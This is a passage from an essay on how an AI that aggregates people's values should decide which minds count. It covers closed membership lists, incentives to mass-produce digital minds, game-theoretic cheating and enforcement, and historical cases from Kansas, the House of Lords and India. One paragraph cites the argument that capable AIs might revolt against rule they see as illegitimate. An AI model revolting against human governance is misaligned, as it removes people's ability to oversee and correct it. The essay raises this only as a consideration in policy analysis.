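The remedy is to keep counting a member's weight after they die. The AI could work out a dead member's wishes from a brain scan or other records, or pass their weight to someone they had named. A killer could destroy the records, and an heir might have a motive for murder, but together the two methods would make mass killing a much less reliable way to gain weight. This would require changing the base that the Arbital article defends, which excludes the dead. Bostrom and Shulman, however, think past generations should very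 plausibly get at least some consideration, such as more than 1% of humanity's total allocation, though they are discussing resources, not votes.

Converting a member of another faction can raise a faction's share even more than killing one. If the same faction converts ten such members, its share goes from 20% to 30%. Bostrom and Shulman warn that technology may make it easy to alter people's motives, and that people could be pressured into extreme loyalty to a faction. Idealization might undo crude brainwashing. The AI could also start from each member's values on the closing date, but it would then ignore anything they had sincerely learned since.

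### Minds that matter but have no weight

Suppose someone starts two identical minds, one a minute before the membership list closes and the other a minute after, so that only the first is a member. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society should consider a Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination, which holds that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if they came into existence in different ways. On this principle, the two minds matter equally.

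A defender of closed lists can accept this and still treat them differently, because equal moral status doesn't always require equal treatment. One of Bostrom and Shulman's examples is copies made by illegal mass replication. They say the law might limit these copies' political power to discourage people from making more, even if similar minds with a different origin keep theirs.

An AI could also avoid harming the excluded minds and look after their welfare while taking its goals only from the members on the list. The excluded minds would then be what Sebo calls stakeholders, whose interests count in a decision, but not participants, who help to make it. Young children are likewise stakeholders in elections but don't vote.

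If this protection depends on the members' idealized wishes, the excluded minds are protected only if the members turn out to be kind, which Moret doubts. The designers could make it more secure by writing it into the AI as a fixed requirement, but they would then be imposing some of their own values, which Yudkowsky wanted to avoid.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether we could accept a proposed arrangement if it applied to non-digital minds in a similar position. This test seems to favour shared weight over a permanently closed list. Most people would probably accept that someone with a thousand clones shouldn't have a thousand votes, but far fewer would accept that nobody born after 2004 should ever have a vote. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that people once used widely accepted arguments for privilege to justify oppressing other humans, and that favouring humans over digital minds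 may turn out to resemble racial supremacy.

Legitimacy is another problem. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance*, a blog essay, argues that a government is illegitimate if it upholds the rights of only a small percentage of the people it governs. A state that upheld only humans' rights could quickly end up in this position if it let a developer mass-produce digital minds on its territory. With two trillion digital minds and eight billion humans, humans would be 0.4% of the population. The essay adds that capable AIs might revolt against rule they saw as illegitimate, even if they had humanlike values.

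But the argument is about upholding rights, which a state could do without giving everyone an equal vote. The essay also gives this concern as a reason to limit the creation of digital minds, because copying them may take fewer resources than protecting them, and a state can protect only so many. Both points support limiting the number of new minds and protecting existing ones. They are objections to a closed list mainly if it leaves the excluded minds with no rights.

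### The dispute over legal personhood

The current debate about the status of AI is mostly about legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Sebo thinks AI systems with interests of their own might be entitled to some basic rights, and that those living in a political community might have a claim to some political rights. He finds it hard to see how democracy could work in its present form with so many kinds of minds and copies of them.

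*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) says that "AI systems must not be granted legal personhood" and that nobody should design them to deserve it. More than 900 people, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon, and 313 organizations have signed it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, lists the ban among the declaration's 33 principles. Another principle opposes AI systems that can replicate themselves.

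Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, also signed. He says that there is no evidence current AIs are conscious, and that building conscious ones would be reckless (Los Angeles Times, *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it*, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, treats whether Claude is conscious as an open question.

Hoel and Aguirre argue in *The Rights Monster* (2026) that an entity needs consciousness to deserve humanlike rights, and that current neural networks probably lack it because of their architecture. They add that even if today's systems were conscious, they would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, and that their swarm-like nature makes this problem worse. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026), Hoel lists control over the political process through votes as one of a person's powers. But he thinks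 it would be wrong to rule out AI personhood merely because AIs run on silicon.

Some American states have already ruled out membership for AIs. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine whose legislatures have introduced or passed laws denying that AI can have consciousness, personhood or moral status. Idaho passed the first in 2022. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, finds that supporters of the Idaho and Utah laws seem to have believed that recognizing other kinds of persons would dilute human rights. The Regulatory Review objects that the laws close the question permanently while research continues. That criticism is fair when a law declares what AIs can experience, although a legislature can repeal its own statutes.

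Some people favour legal personhood for AIs because an AI that could own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits might have more to gain from cooperating with humans. Some of these supporters would withhold the vote for now, partly because nobody has a good way to stop people from packing an electorate with copies. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that United States law could recognize some future AIs as persons and still let humans switch them off, if the shutdown were reversible and preserved the system's state. An AI that counted every legal person would then have to decide how much weight to give the suspended ones. If it gave them full weight, a faction could gain influence by filling its storage with switched-off AIs.

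Legal personhood and membership are separate questions. Children and companies are legal persons in many countries but can't vote, and an AI could likewise protect digital persons without giving them any weight in its goals. A law denying personhood to digital minds wouldn't necessarily stop a race to create them, because the AI might use its own definition of a member.

The declaration's demand that nobody design AIs that deserve personhood would also avoid the problem, since a closed list would wrong no such minds if none existed. But the wording doesn't clearly cover emulations of human brains, which are the minds Dr. Evil uses. *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that we may have no choice, since sentience could emerge unintentionally in current or future systems.

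## Would rival factions keep to a closed or capped rule?

A faction can get around a closed or capped rule by secretly adding minds to the count, or by creating them openly and waiting for the rule to change. Inspectors and good records help against cheating, but they can't stop the members from later deciding to count the new minds.

### Cheating when the AI counts once

The two equal factions from before each start with one unit of original members, compete for a stake of 100, and pay 1 for each new unit. If both obey a closed list, each nets 50. If only A cheats and the AI counts its new minds, A grows to 9 units and nets 82, while B gets 10. If both cheat, they are in the full race and net 26 each.

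This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both kept it than if both broke it. If B keeps the agreement, A can get 82 by breaking it, instead of 50 by keeping it. If B races and has 25 units, A would get 26 by racing too, but less than 4 by staying at one unit.

However, A gets 82 only if B doesn't respond. If B sees the new minds in time and responds by creating its own best number of minds, the most A can net by cheating is 26, so A would do better to obey. Factions that can watch each other and build quickly might therefore keep an agreement even if the AI counts only once. But each would have to keep spare hardware ready, and nobody can easily tell whether a faction is keeping it to respond to cheating or to cheat first. Watching also fails if a faction can fill its hardware with new minds just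 before the count.

A quota is less tempting to break than a closed list. The table compares the two.

| | Closed list | Quota of 4 new units each |
|---|---|---|
| Each nets if both obey | 50 | 46 |
| A lone cheat nets | 82 | 61 |
| Each nets in a full race | 26 | 26 |

Faction A gains 32 by cheating under the closed list but only about 15 under the quota, because extra minds shift the total less when more minds already count. In exchange, each faction gives up 4 to make minds that leave their shares unchanged. A quota is also harder to police, because the AI has to know which faction each mind belongs to as well as when somebody made it, while a closed list requires only the last of these.

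### When the AI counts repeatedly

If the AI recalculates its target every few years, B can punish A at later counts. Suppose both obey until one of them cheats, and from then on they race at every count, paying for their minds again each time. A cheat gains 32 once and then loses 24 at every later count, which is the difference between 50 and 26. Let δ be the discount factor, meaning how much a faction values a payoff at the next count as a fraction of the same payoff now. The later losses are worth 24δ/(1 − δ), so obeying is at least as good as cheating if

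24δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 32.

This gives δ ≥ 32/56, or about 0.57. Under the quota, the figure is 0.43.

That isn't very demanding, since a faction that values each year's payoffs 5% less than the previous year's would obey even if the counts were ten years apart. The threat is also believable, because once A is racing, B does better by racing too.

But δ has to include the chance that there will be another count, so even a perfectly patient faction would cheat if it thought that chance was below 57%. If A could hide its cheating through two counts instead of one, the required δ would rise to 0.76. And if everyone knows which count is the last, nobody has a reason to obey the rule at that one. Obeying at the count before it then can't secure any later cooperation, so nobody has a reason to obey there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier count.

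If the AI fixes its target only once, there is no later count in which to punish cheating. Even if several counts are planned, a faction that cheats successfully might use its 90% of the weight to cancel the rest. B could punish A through their other dealings, such as trade, if they have any. But A would have to lose more than 32, nearly a third of the whole stake, and by then it would have a powerful AI largely on its side.

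### How certain exclusion has to be

At the start, each unit of new minds costs a faction 1 and would give it weight worth 25 if the AI counted them. A faction therefore gains by making some if it thinks there is more than a 4% chance that they will count. This threshold is the same whether the chance comes from inspectors missing the minds or from a later change in the rule.

If the only penalty is to leave illicit minds out of the count, inspectors would have to catch at least 96% of them to deter anyone, even if the rule were certain to last, and 99.6% if new minds cost a tenth as much. No realistic system of this kind would deter a faction whose minds cost almost nothing, like Dr. Evil's compressed copies.

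Larger fines reduce the share of illicit units that inspectors need to catch. The share is 80% with a fine of 5 for each illicit unit and 48% with a fine of 25. If a faction loses all its weight when caught, including that of its original members, a 36% chance of discovery is enough, assuming that making more minds doesn't raise that chance.

But this last penalty would fall mostly on people who did nothing wrong. A billion members of a faction could lose their say because a few of its leaders filled a data centre with copies. A rival could also try to frame the faction by planting minds that look like its own. Punishing the copies would be fairer in some cases, but it might not deter anyone. Bostrom and Shulman point out that threats of personal punishment don't work on minds designed to sacrifice themselves for a group, so the law might have to target their creators or the group's goals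 instead.

### Why members might reopen the list

A faction that makes its minds openly needs the other members to relent, but it doesn't need to fool them. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why governments often relent. The best policy to announce may no longer be the best to carry out when the time comes, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

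One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build. If the government announced that it would never pay for dams there, and people believed it, they would stay away. But once people have built houses, protecting them may be better than letting them flood. People can foresee this, so they build.

Existing members might sincerely promise to ignore any new minds. But once a billion new minds exist, refusing them any say could seem cruel, since they didn't choose how they came into existence. They would also have friends among the existing members. Shulman and Bostrom consider the argument that we may favour those who belong to our own communities. They reply that digital minds working as administrators, advisers or personal assistants could have closer ties to us than human strangers on the other side of the world.

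Idealizing people's values would make the promise harder to keep. If their idealized values are more generous, the AI might reopen the list of who counts on their behalf, even if they firmly refuse to do so today.

Expectations about reopening can also be self-fulfilling. If both factions put the chance of reopening at 4% or less, neither stockpiles minds, so there are few excluded minds to plead for and the chance stays low. If they put it at 20%, they make eight new units between them, four times the original population, and excluding that many would be much harder. The threshold is even lower for a faction that already runs digital minds for their labour, because it gives up nothing extra for the chance that they will count.

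A government would do better to ban building on the flood plain, or to build the dam and bill the owners for it, than to threaten to let houses flood. The ban corresponds to limiting the creation of minds. Billing the owners is roughly like making creators share their weight with new minds, which lets members admit the minds without rewarding the creators. This sharing rule would probably last longer than a closed list, though the creators would still press for full weight.

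### When members choose the new members

In *Voting for Voters* (1998), Barberà, Maschler and Shalev model a club whose members decide who else can join. The club lasts for a known number of stages, nobody leaves, and one member's vote is enough to admit a candidate. In the simplest version, a member gains 1 for each stage spent with a friend and loses slightly more than 1 for each stage spent with an enemy. The club's admission rule resembles an open rule, since any faction can bring in minds without asking the others.

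With two or more founders, in one equilibrium everybody votes for every candidate. No founder can change the result alone, because the others would admit everyone anyway. A club can therefore let in people whom all its founders dislike.

The founders of a club may do better by waiting to admit their friends. In one example with two stages, two founders each have one friend among four candidates. If both admit their friends at once, each founder has a friend and an enemy in the club for two stages. They would slightly prefer to wait until the last stage, so that the friend and enemy are in the club for only one. But each is tempted to admit a friend early while the other waits. To prevent this, they can threaten to admit all the remaining candidates if either breaks the agreement.

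Barberà and colleagues doubt that people would believe such a threat, because whoever carries it out must also live with the enemies. This threat is less credible than the threat to race in the repeated contest, where B gains by racing once A has started. Even if it works, it only delays the admissions, and both friends join at the last opportunity.

In a larger example, the founders give up restraint one at a time. Three founders have one, two and four friends, and those friends would bring in friends of their own at the second stage. At first, only the founder with four friends gains by admitting them early, since they would bring in just three enemies. Once those three are coming anyway, the founder with two friends has less to lose by admitting those friends early, and then so does the founder with one. The founders end up with payoffs of about −14, −10 and −2, compared with about −5,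 −3 and +1 if they had all waited until the last stage.

Digital factions could follow the same path. A faction that can make minds with very few resources might start, and its additions might lead others who would otherwise have kept to the rule to stop defending it. The comparison is loose, because friends in the model don't carry weight in a shared target, and the founders care only about who they associate with.

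Barberà and colleagues also describe a case in which the founders play chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If neither founder admits a friend early, both get 0. If one does, that founder gets 1 and the other gets −3, and if both do, each gets −4. A founder therefore does better to hold back if the other has already admitted a friend.

The two-faction contest would become like this if a race also risked war or some other disaster, so that each side expected less from a race than from giving way. Each faction would then want to act first and make sure its rival knew. An agreement to take turns or draw lots could help. In the club, if the founders randomize separately, each expects −1.5. If a trusted device picks one of the three better outcomes at random and gives each founder only their own instruction, each expects about −0.67, and neither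 gains by disobeying.

### Rules for changing the rule

The members could make a closed list harder to reopen by requiring more than a simple majority to do so. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson, 2000) studies when such protections last. In its model, a society needs s votes to approve an ordinary change and S votes to change s itself. This pair of rules is called self-stable if no alternative to s has the support of at least S voters. Each voter knows how likely they are to favour change, but not which proposals will come up.

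A closed list of who counts would be weak if reopening it took a two-thirds vote but a simple majority could abolish the two-thirds rule. California's rule for school bonds had this weakness. Until 2000, a school bond needed two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that requirement. Proposition 39 lowered it to 55% and passed with 53.4%, which wouldn't have been enough to pass a school bond under either the old rule or the new one.

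Even a consistent two-thirds requirement can fail. Barberà and Jackson give an example with 16 voters, 11 very likely to favour change and 5 very unlikely to. The 11 would like an ordinary change to need only six votes, while the 5 would like it to need 14. If the society starts with majority rule and lets two-thirds of its voters amend it, the 11 have just enough votes to lower the threshold to six. If the ordinary changes were admissions of new minds, six of the 16 members could then admit them.

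They prove that majority rule for ordinary decisions, paired with unanimity for changing that rule, is self-stable in every society of this kind, because there is always at least one voter who doesn't want the threshold lowered and one who doesn't want it raised. This suggests protecting a membership list's admission rule with a unanimity requirement, though a single member could then demand large concessions for agreeing to any change.

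Their theorem assumes a fixed set of voters, but admitting minds changes who votes next. They mention in a footnote that a decision to admit a member may also be irreversible. If it is, supporters of reopening need to win only once, and with a 2% chance each year they have a 64% chance of doing so within 50 years.

In *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin analyse decisions that change who has power over later decisions. They show that if people care enough about the future and their preferences don't form cycles, an arrangement lasts unless a group with the power to change it prefers another arrangement that would itself last. In one example, an elite prefers a constitutional monarchy to an absolute one but refuses to introduce it, because it would lead to democracy, which the elite likes least.

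Members could keep a closed list for the same reason. Suppose 60 of 100 members would like to admit 30 digital minds but oppose an open rule, while the other 40 want an open rule. If a simple majority decides, the 30 newcomers would join the 40, giving them 70 of 130 votes, enough to adopt the open rule. The 60 can foresee this, so they keep out even the 30 they would like to admit. If later changes needed two-thirds of the vote, the 70 would fall short and the 60 could safely admit the newcomers.

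Foresight doesn't stop a faction from changing the list if it would still be in control afterward, such as a bare majority that votes in a thousand loyal minds. A closed list that a simple majority can amend is therefore safe only while no faction or alliance has a reliable majority.

### Inspectors and registers

Bostrom and Shulman think society will need to govern what happens on any hardware that can hold digital minds, including private computers. They suggest that a digital mind could do the inspecting. It would have full access to a computer, report whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be public, so everyone could check how it worked. Such an inspector would remove one of the main objections to searching every computer, that inspectors would learn everybody's secrets.

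But they also expect that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide. An encrypted archive of stored minds might look like any other encrypted file, and compressed copies like Dr. Evil's need little space. Running minds are easier to find because they use chips and electricity. If the AI counted only running minds, inspectors could concentrate on large computing sites.

A closed list needs less inspection than a general ban on creating minds. The AI could require every member to appear in a register that the factions completed on the closing date, with each faction keeping a copy so that nobody could secretly change it. A hidden archive would be useless unless its owner had put false names in the register or the members later reopened the list. Factions would have to check the register thoroughly before it closed, but they wouldn't have to keep searching the world's computers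 afterwards.

### Treaty bots

Rivals who don't trust each other could also build AIs to enforce their agreement, which Bostrom and Shulman call "treaty bots". Since software can be copied exactly, every bot could have the same commitment to the treaty. Bots could also enforce terms that require judgment, such as a ban on disguising one faction's minds as another's, which might be hard to define in a legal contract. For many such tasks, the bots would need at least human-level intelligence.

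The two sides could jointly build a bot that both can understand. Bostrom and Shulman note that this fails if one side can't detect a hidden weakness that the other has planted. Alternatively, the less skilled side could design the bot and the more skilled side could inspect it, which makes it harder to hide something from the inspector. This fails if the less skilled side can't design a good enough bot.

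Both methods work best between factions of similar ability. If one faction is far ahead, its rival may be unable to check a bot or build one, and the leader may also be able to make new minds most cheaply. A race could also be over before the bots are ready, if people can copy minds before they can build trustworthy bots.

The AI that counts the members is an obvious candidate to enforce the rule, because the factions already have to trust it with their future. Its designers could write the closed list into its goals, but this conflicts with Yudkowsky's wish to keep the whole procedure replaceable and with Bostrom and Shulman's advice against early permanent choices. A bot that enforced the closing date only until the first count would be a smaller commitment. It would stop last-minute additions but wouldn't prevent stockpiling, because the members could still admit others later.

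The same technology could also strengthen the factions against any common authority. Bostrom and Shulman warn that better coordination within smaller groups can undermine coordination between them, as when companies form a cartel and resist regulation together. A faction with perfectly loyal enforcement bots would find it easier to organize secret cheating.

### Threatening to discount copies

One reader of the Dr. Evil story proposed that the AI announce a binding commitment that if anyone made a trillion copies of himself, it would kill them all. Anyone who understood the AI's code would then have no reason to make the copies, so the AI would increase utility without ever having to carry out the threat.

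Wei Dai asked whose utility function the reader had in mind. If the AI gets its goals from everyone who exists, and Dr. Evil's copies already have 99% of the weight, those goals give it no reason to kill the copies. An AI that waits for the count before deciding on its threats would therefore side with Dr. Evil. The threat to kill the copies works only if the designers build it in before the count and make it independent of the result, which means deciding for themselves that some minds don't deserve equal weight.

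A threat to give copies no extra weight is better than a threat to kill them. It would be more credible and less cruel to minds that are not to blame for their maker's plan. But for it to work, factions must also know about it and expect the AI to recognize copies as copies. If Dr. Evil thinks one distinctive experience is enough to make each copy a separate person, he will still make them.

### Making the outcome matter less

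All these methods are meant to keep factions from pursuing a prize of 100. The factions could instead make the prize smaller by agreeing on guarantees that let the loser still expect a good future. In the two-faction example, with new units still costing 1, a smaller prize has several effects.

| Contested stake | New units in a full race | Gain from cheating alone | Illicit minds inspectors must catch |
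|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48 | 32 | 96% |
| 25 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 84% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.7 | 60% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The last column assumes that inspectors merely exclude the minds they catch. Cutting the stake by 90% nearly ends the race, and cutting it by 96% removes the reason to start.

Shulman and Bostrom's compromise, which gives humans 0.01% of resources and super-beneficiaries the rest, is a bargain of this kind. If they are right about how much humans would value that share, guaranteeing it leaves humans with at most a tenth of their original stake. Supporters of the total view would give up even less. Bostrom and Shulman add that it doesn't matter on such views where or when good lives occur, so supporters' share of the future could consist mostly of distant galaxies, which few other people are competing for.

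The bargain works because the two sides want different things and humans don't need much of the universe to live very well. It would do little for factions that can't both be satisfied, however much there is to divide. If one faction wants everyone to follow its religion, or wants nobody anywhere to suffer, then any region its rival controls is a loss to it. Guarantees also have to go to the original members or factions, because guaranteeing a share to every mind would give factions a new reason to create minds.

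The factions must also keep the bargain once they know who has won. Shulman and Bostrom say it is easier to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both do well than to stop one side from later trampling the other. One of their suggestions is to create a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement and who would design later generations to do the same. Like the race itself, this would mean creating minds en masse for political purposes, but both sides would agree to it and the new minds would protect the loser. If one faction built most of them, however, the other would have good reason to doubt their loyalty.

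### Who would agree to close the list?

In the example of two equal factions, a closed list leaves both better off than a race. If the factions differ in size or costs, they may not both gain. Small factions with cheap hardware have the most to lose, because a closed list keeps them outnumbered when they could otherwise catch up by creating more minds.

In the earlier example of a majority with 90 members, a minority with 10 and a stake of 500, a race raises the minority's net payoff from 50 to 135 and cuts the majority's from 450 to 215. The majority could offer the minority extra weight in return for agreeing to a closed list. Both sides would prefer a closed list to a race if the list gave the minority between 27% and 57% of the weight.

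If the minority could make minds for a third of what the majority pays, it would net about 176 in a race, so it would demand at least 35%. Each of its members would then have almost five times as much weight as a member of the majority. This deal would avoid a wasteful race, but it would abandon equal weight for each person and reward the minority for being able to start a race. The two sides would also have to agree on a figure within a wide range. Bostrom and Shulman expect AI to help more with enforcing agreements than with reaching them, partly because each side may threaten to walk away to get better terms.

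Factions can agree more easily before they know who will have the cheapest hardware. In the earlier example with unequal costs, the faction paying 1 per unit nets 57.25 from a race, and the faction paying 3 nets 9.25. If each thinks it is equally likely to be either one, it expects 33.25 from a race and would accept a closed list worth 50. Once they know their costs, the faction with cheaper hardware would refuse unless the other offered it more than half the weight.

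People who belong to no faction should support an early closing date most strongly, because they lose weight in a race and gain nothing from it. In the world of eight billion people, they started with half the membership, enough to be valuable allies for any faction that wanted to close the list. But each of them could leave the campaigning to others. The minds and children who would arrive after the closing date have no say in the negotiations, so the easiest agreement for existing members to reach is one that disadvantages these newcomers.

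## What happened when human institutions counted new members?

Governments have often had to decide who counts when one side could gain power by having more people. In the 1850s, both sides of the dispute over slavery sent people to Kansas, where voters would decide whether to allow it. British monarchs could create as many members of the House of Lords as they liked. India froze each state's number of seats in parliament so that states with fast-growing populations wouldn't gain power over the others, and Lebanon stopped holding censuses.

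### Kansas, 1854–1861

In 1854 the Kansas–Nebraska Act let settlers in the new Kansas territory decide whether to allow slavery. Any free white man over 21 who lived in Kansas could vote in its first elections. Buchkoski (2024), in *Imagining a Northern Kansas*, describes how Eli Thayer, a Massachusetts educator and politician, chose organized emigration as the way to stop slavery from spreading west. He founded a company to send antislavery settlers.

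According to the Kansas Historical Society's *New England Emigrant Aid Company Papers*, the company's backers hoped to raise $5 million and send 20,000 people. It sent about 450 in 1854 and about 800 the next spring. One encyclopedia entry, *Emigrant Aid Company*, puts the eventual total at 1,240, while another, *New England Emigrant Aid Company*, puts it at about 3,000 and the company's spending at roughly $192,000. Depending on the total used, that is $64 to $155 per settler, although much of the money went to hotels, schools and mills. Barry, in *Emigrant Aid Parties*, says there is no way to estimate how many people left their parties on the way to Kansas or went home after a short stay.

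Newspapers had spread the figure of 20,000, and many people in Missouri, the slave state next door, believed that a rich company was about to take over Kansas. They were reacting to a much larger migration than the one that took place. Kansas was due to elect its first legislature on 30 March 1855. Civil War on the Western Border's *The Contested Election of 1855* describes a proslavery broadside which argued that the law set no minimum residence, so a man's presence in Kansas on election day was all the proof he needed.

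Thousands of Missourians took this advice. According to the account in the Kansas Collection, they came armed, with tents and provisions, and their organizers sent companies to every council district. A census a month earlier had found 2,905 eligible voters. More than 6,300 votes were cast, of which only 1,410 were legal. Cutler's *History of the State of Kansas* lists 97 eligible voters and 142 votes in the first representative district. The town of Leavenworth recorded five times as many votes as it had inhabitants. Proslavery candidates won almost every seat.

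Missourians said the aid company was importing voters too, and a 1918 history on the local history site KSGenWeb accepts the charge, partly because of a report in a Massachusetts newspaper. But the company had moved only about 1,250 people by the end of that spring, including women and children, while close to 4,900 people voted illegally in a single day. It was easier to bring in false voters, who needed only a horse and a few days' food, than real settlers, who had to move their households more than a thousand miles and then make a living.

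The territory's governor, Andrew Reeder, tried to enforce the residence rule. In testimony posted on KSGenWeb, he said he had allowed five days for complaints and that even the most remote polling place was within three days' journey of his office. He rejected the results in a few districts and ordered new elections there, but let the others stand because nobody had filed a complaint in time. The new legislature then expelled the antislavery members who had won the repeat elections. Antislavery settlers set up their own government, and armed bands from both sides fought for several years.

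The false voters won the first legislature, but they did not make Kansas a slave state. In October 1857 Oxford, a hamlet with only a handful of houses, reported 1,628 votes. A later governor, Robert Walker, threw them out, and the antislavery side won the legislature. The next year voters rejected a proslavery constitution by about 11,300 to 1,800, and Kansas joined the Union as a free state in 1861.

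By then Kansas had about 107,000 people, so the aid company had sent at most 3% of them. KSGenWeb's *emigrant aid societies*, from a 1912 reference work, nevertheless calls the company's work one of the greatest factors in making Kansas free, because its publicity drew many settlers it didn't pay for. That is plausible but hard to measure, since cheap land would have drawn many of them anyway.

### The House of Lords

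The monarch could create any number of new peers in the House of Lords on the advice of ministers, so whoever controlled the government could enlarge the house that had to approve its laws.

In 1711 the Tory government wanted to end a long war with France, but the House of Lords opposed its peace terms. Around the turn of the year, Queen Anne created twelve peers within a few days, enough to give the government a majority. The Earl of Wharton, an opponent, asked whether the twelve would vote through their foreman, like a jury, suggesting that they would all vote the same way.

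Seven years later a Whig government tried to stop anyone from doing this again. Its Peerage Bill of 1719 would have let the monarch add six more English peers, and after that create a new one only when an old title died out. The ministers had a majority in the Lords, and they feared what the king's son, who was on bad terms with his father, might do once he became king. The Lords, who already had their titles, passed the bill easily. In the House of Commons, where some members hoped to become peers, Robert Walpole argued that it would shut the families of country gentlemen out of the peerage for good, and the Commons defeated it by 269 votes to 177.

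Later governments only needed to threaten to create new peers. In 1832 the Lords were blocking a bill to reform elections to the Commons, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, asked William IV for at least fifty new peers. The king refused, Grey resigned, and the king gave way when nobody else could form a government. Most of the bill's opponents then stayed away from the vote. In 1911 the Lords faced a bill to end their power to veto most laws. George V had privately agreed to create as many peers as were needed to pass it, and the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, had a list of about 250 candidates. The Lords passed the bill by 131 votes to 114. In both cases, enough peers chose to lose one vote rather than lose their majority permanently.

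After the reform of 1911, the Lords could only delay most bills, so a government had much less to gain by packing the house. The house grew anyway. Since 1958 prime ministers have been able to appoint an unlimited number of members for life, whose titles their heirs do not inherit. Russell, in *House of Lords reform*, argues that uncontrolled appointments and growing size are undermining the chamber.

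In 2017, a committee chaired by Lord Burns proposed shrinking the House of Lords to 600 members and capping it there. New members would serve for 15 years, and only one would join for every two who left until the house reached 600. PoliticsHome's *MPs call for number of peers to be slashed* reports that a Commons committee backed the plan, which would have cut about 200 members over 11 years. But the plan depended on prime ministers choosing to limit their appointments. Electoral Reform Society's *The already super-sized House of Lords is about to get bigger* (2020) quotes a letter in which the Lord Speaker says that 56 people had joined between the 2017 election and July 2020, when the two-for-one principle would have allowed 45.

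| Date | Members |
|---|---|
| After the reform of 1999 | 690 |
| End of the 2015–16 session | 807 |
| July 2020 | 792 |
| June 2026 | 775 |
| September 2026 | 797 |

The first two figures come from UK Parliament's *House of Lords data dashboard*, the third from the Lord Speaker's letter, and the last two from UK Parliament's *Lords membership* and *Find Members of the House of Lords*.

In 1999 the UK Parliament removed most House of Lords members who had inherited their seats but let up to 92 stay. Its *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* (2026) ended that exception. The House of Lords Library counted 85 hereditary members in March 2026, of whom 44 were Conservatives and only 4 were from the governing Labour Party. They lost the right to sit on 29 April, but 29 of them received life peerages and could stay or return, so the change removed 56 people. The Prime Minister's Office then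 announced more life peers in *Political Peerages July 2026* (2026), and the house grew by 22 between June and September.

The Electoral Reform Society's *Latest peerages mean government has replaced the hereditary peers* calls the appointments to the House of Lords an "endless arms race of new peerages". The government said Labour needed more peers because the Conservatives could slow its bills. In a race like this, each side justifies its appointments by pointing to the other's members. But patronage also explains many of the appointments, since a peerage is an easy way to reward a donor or a retired minister, and no party has had a majority in the Lords since 1999.

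The next reform may be a retirement age. Full Fact's *Gov Tracker* (2026) reports that a Lords committee recommended one in July 2026, starting at 85 and falling in steps to 80. Figures in UK Parliament's *Peers* (2026) imply that a flat retirement age of 80 would remove 250 current members in July 2029, nearly a third of the house. Without a cap on the size of the house, a prime minister could replace all of them. Karsunke's *What comes next?* (2026) finds broad agreement among scholars and reformers on such a cap, but none has yet become law.

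### India's frozen seats

India's constitution originally divided the seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, among the states by population after each census. In the 1970s the government was promoting smaller families, and a state that succeeded would have lost seats to states that didn't. A 1976 constitutional amendment therefore froze each state's seats based on the 1971 census, as Onmanorama's *Delimitation Bill* (2026) explains. The freeze was supposed to last about 25 years, but in 2001 parliament extended it until the first census after 2026.

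This isn't quite a closed list, because people born since 1971 can vote. But they share the seats their state already had, so each vote carries less weight as the state's population grows. This works like the rule that makes people share their own weight with the minds they create.

Hindustan Times' *What will 2051 look like in terms of population?* compares the mostly northern, Hindi-speaking states with the five southern ones. The northern group had 1.64 times as many people as the southern group in 1971 and 2.17 times as many in 2011, and official projections put the ratio at 2.63 by 2036. But the northern group has kept about 1.7 times as many seats. A southerner therefore had about 27% more representation than a northerner in 2011, and would have about 50% more in 2036.

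With the freeze about to run out, southern leaders began campaigning to keep it. *Southern states reject population formula, seek GDP-based representation* (Mohan, 2025) reports that leaders from several states met in March 2025 and asked for another 25 years. M. K. Stalin, then chief minister of Tamil Nadu, said his state could lose at least 8 of its 39 seats. The chief minister of Telangana wanted the south's share of seats to rise from 24% to 33%, to match its contribution to the economy. That demand resembles Carol's proposal to weight people by their present influence, and the chief minister's own voters would gain from it.

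In April 2026 the national government tried to end the freeze. Its bill raised the maximum size of the Lok Sabha from 550 to 850 and let parliament decide by ordinary law which census to use. The Indian Express' *Delimitation, women's reservation, balancing North-South divide* (2026) points out that ministers had promised the south wouldn't lose out, but the bills didn't specify how. NDTV Profit's *850-Seat Parliament A Step Closer As Delimitation Bill Crosses Lok Sabha Hurdle* (2026) reports 298 votes in favour and 230 against. An amendment needs two-thirds of those voting, so the bill fell 54 votes short.

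The government returned in November with a bill that gave the southern leaders what they had asked for. Every state would get 50% more seats, and the states' shares would stay frozen until 2051. The Lok Sabha passed it on 1 December by 363 votes to 166. Mint's *Rajya Sabha passes Delimitation Bill with 177 votes in favour* (2026) reports that the upper house passed it two days later by 177 to 65. Stalin's party voted for it after getting a written commitment that Tamil Nadu would keep its 7.18% of the seats. A party from Odisha agreed to support the bill after the government agreed to increase the state's seats from 21 to 32, rounding up from 31.5. At least 14 of the 28 state legislatures still had to ratify the amendment before it could go to the president, according to DNA's *Delimitation and women's reservation bills head to Rajya Sabha* (2026).

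If they do, a temporary measure will have lasted 75 years. It survived in April because a simple majority couldn't change it, the kind of protection Barberà and Jackson studied. Party loyalties as well as regional interests shaped the vote. Each extension makes the next decision harder, because the longer the freeze lasts, the more seats the south stands to lose when it ends.

### Lebanon's missing census

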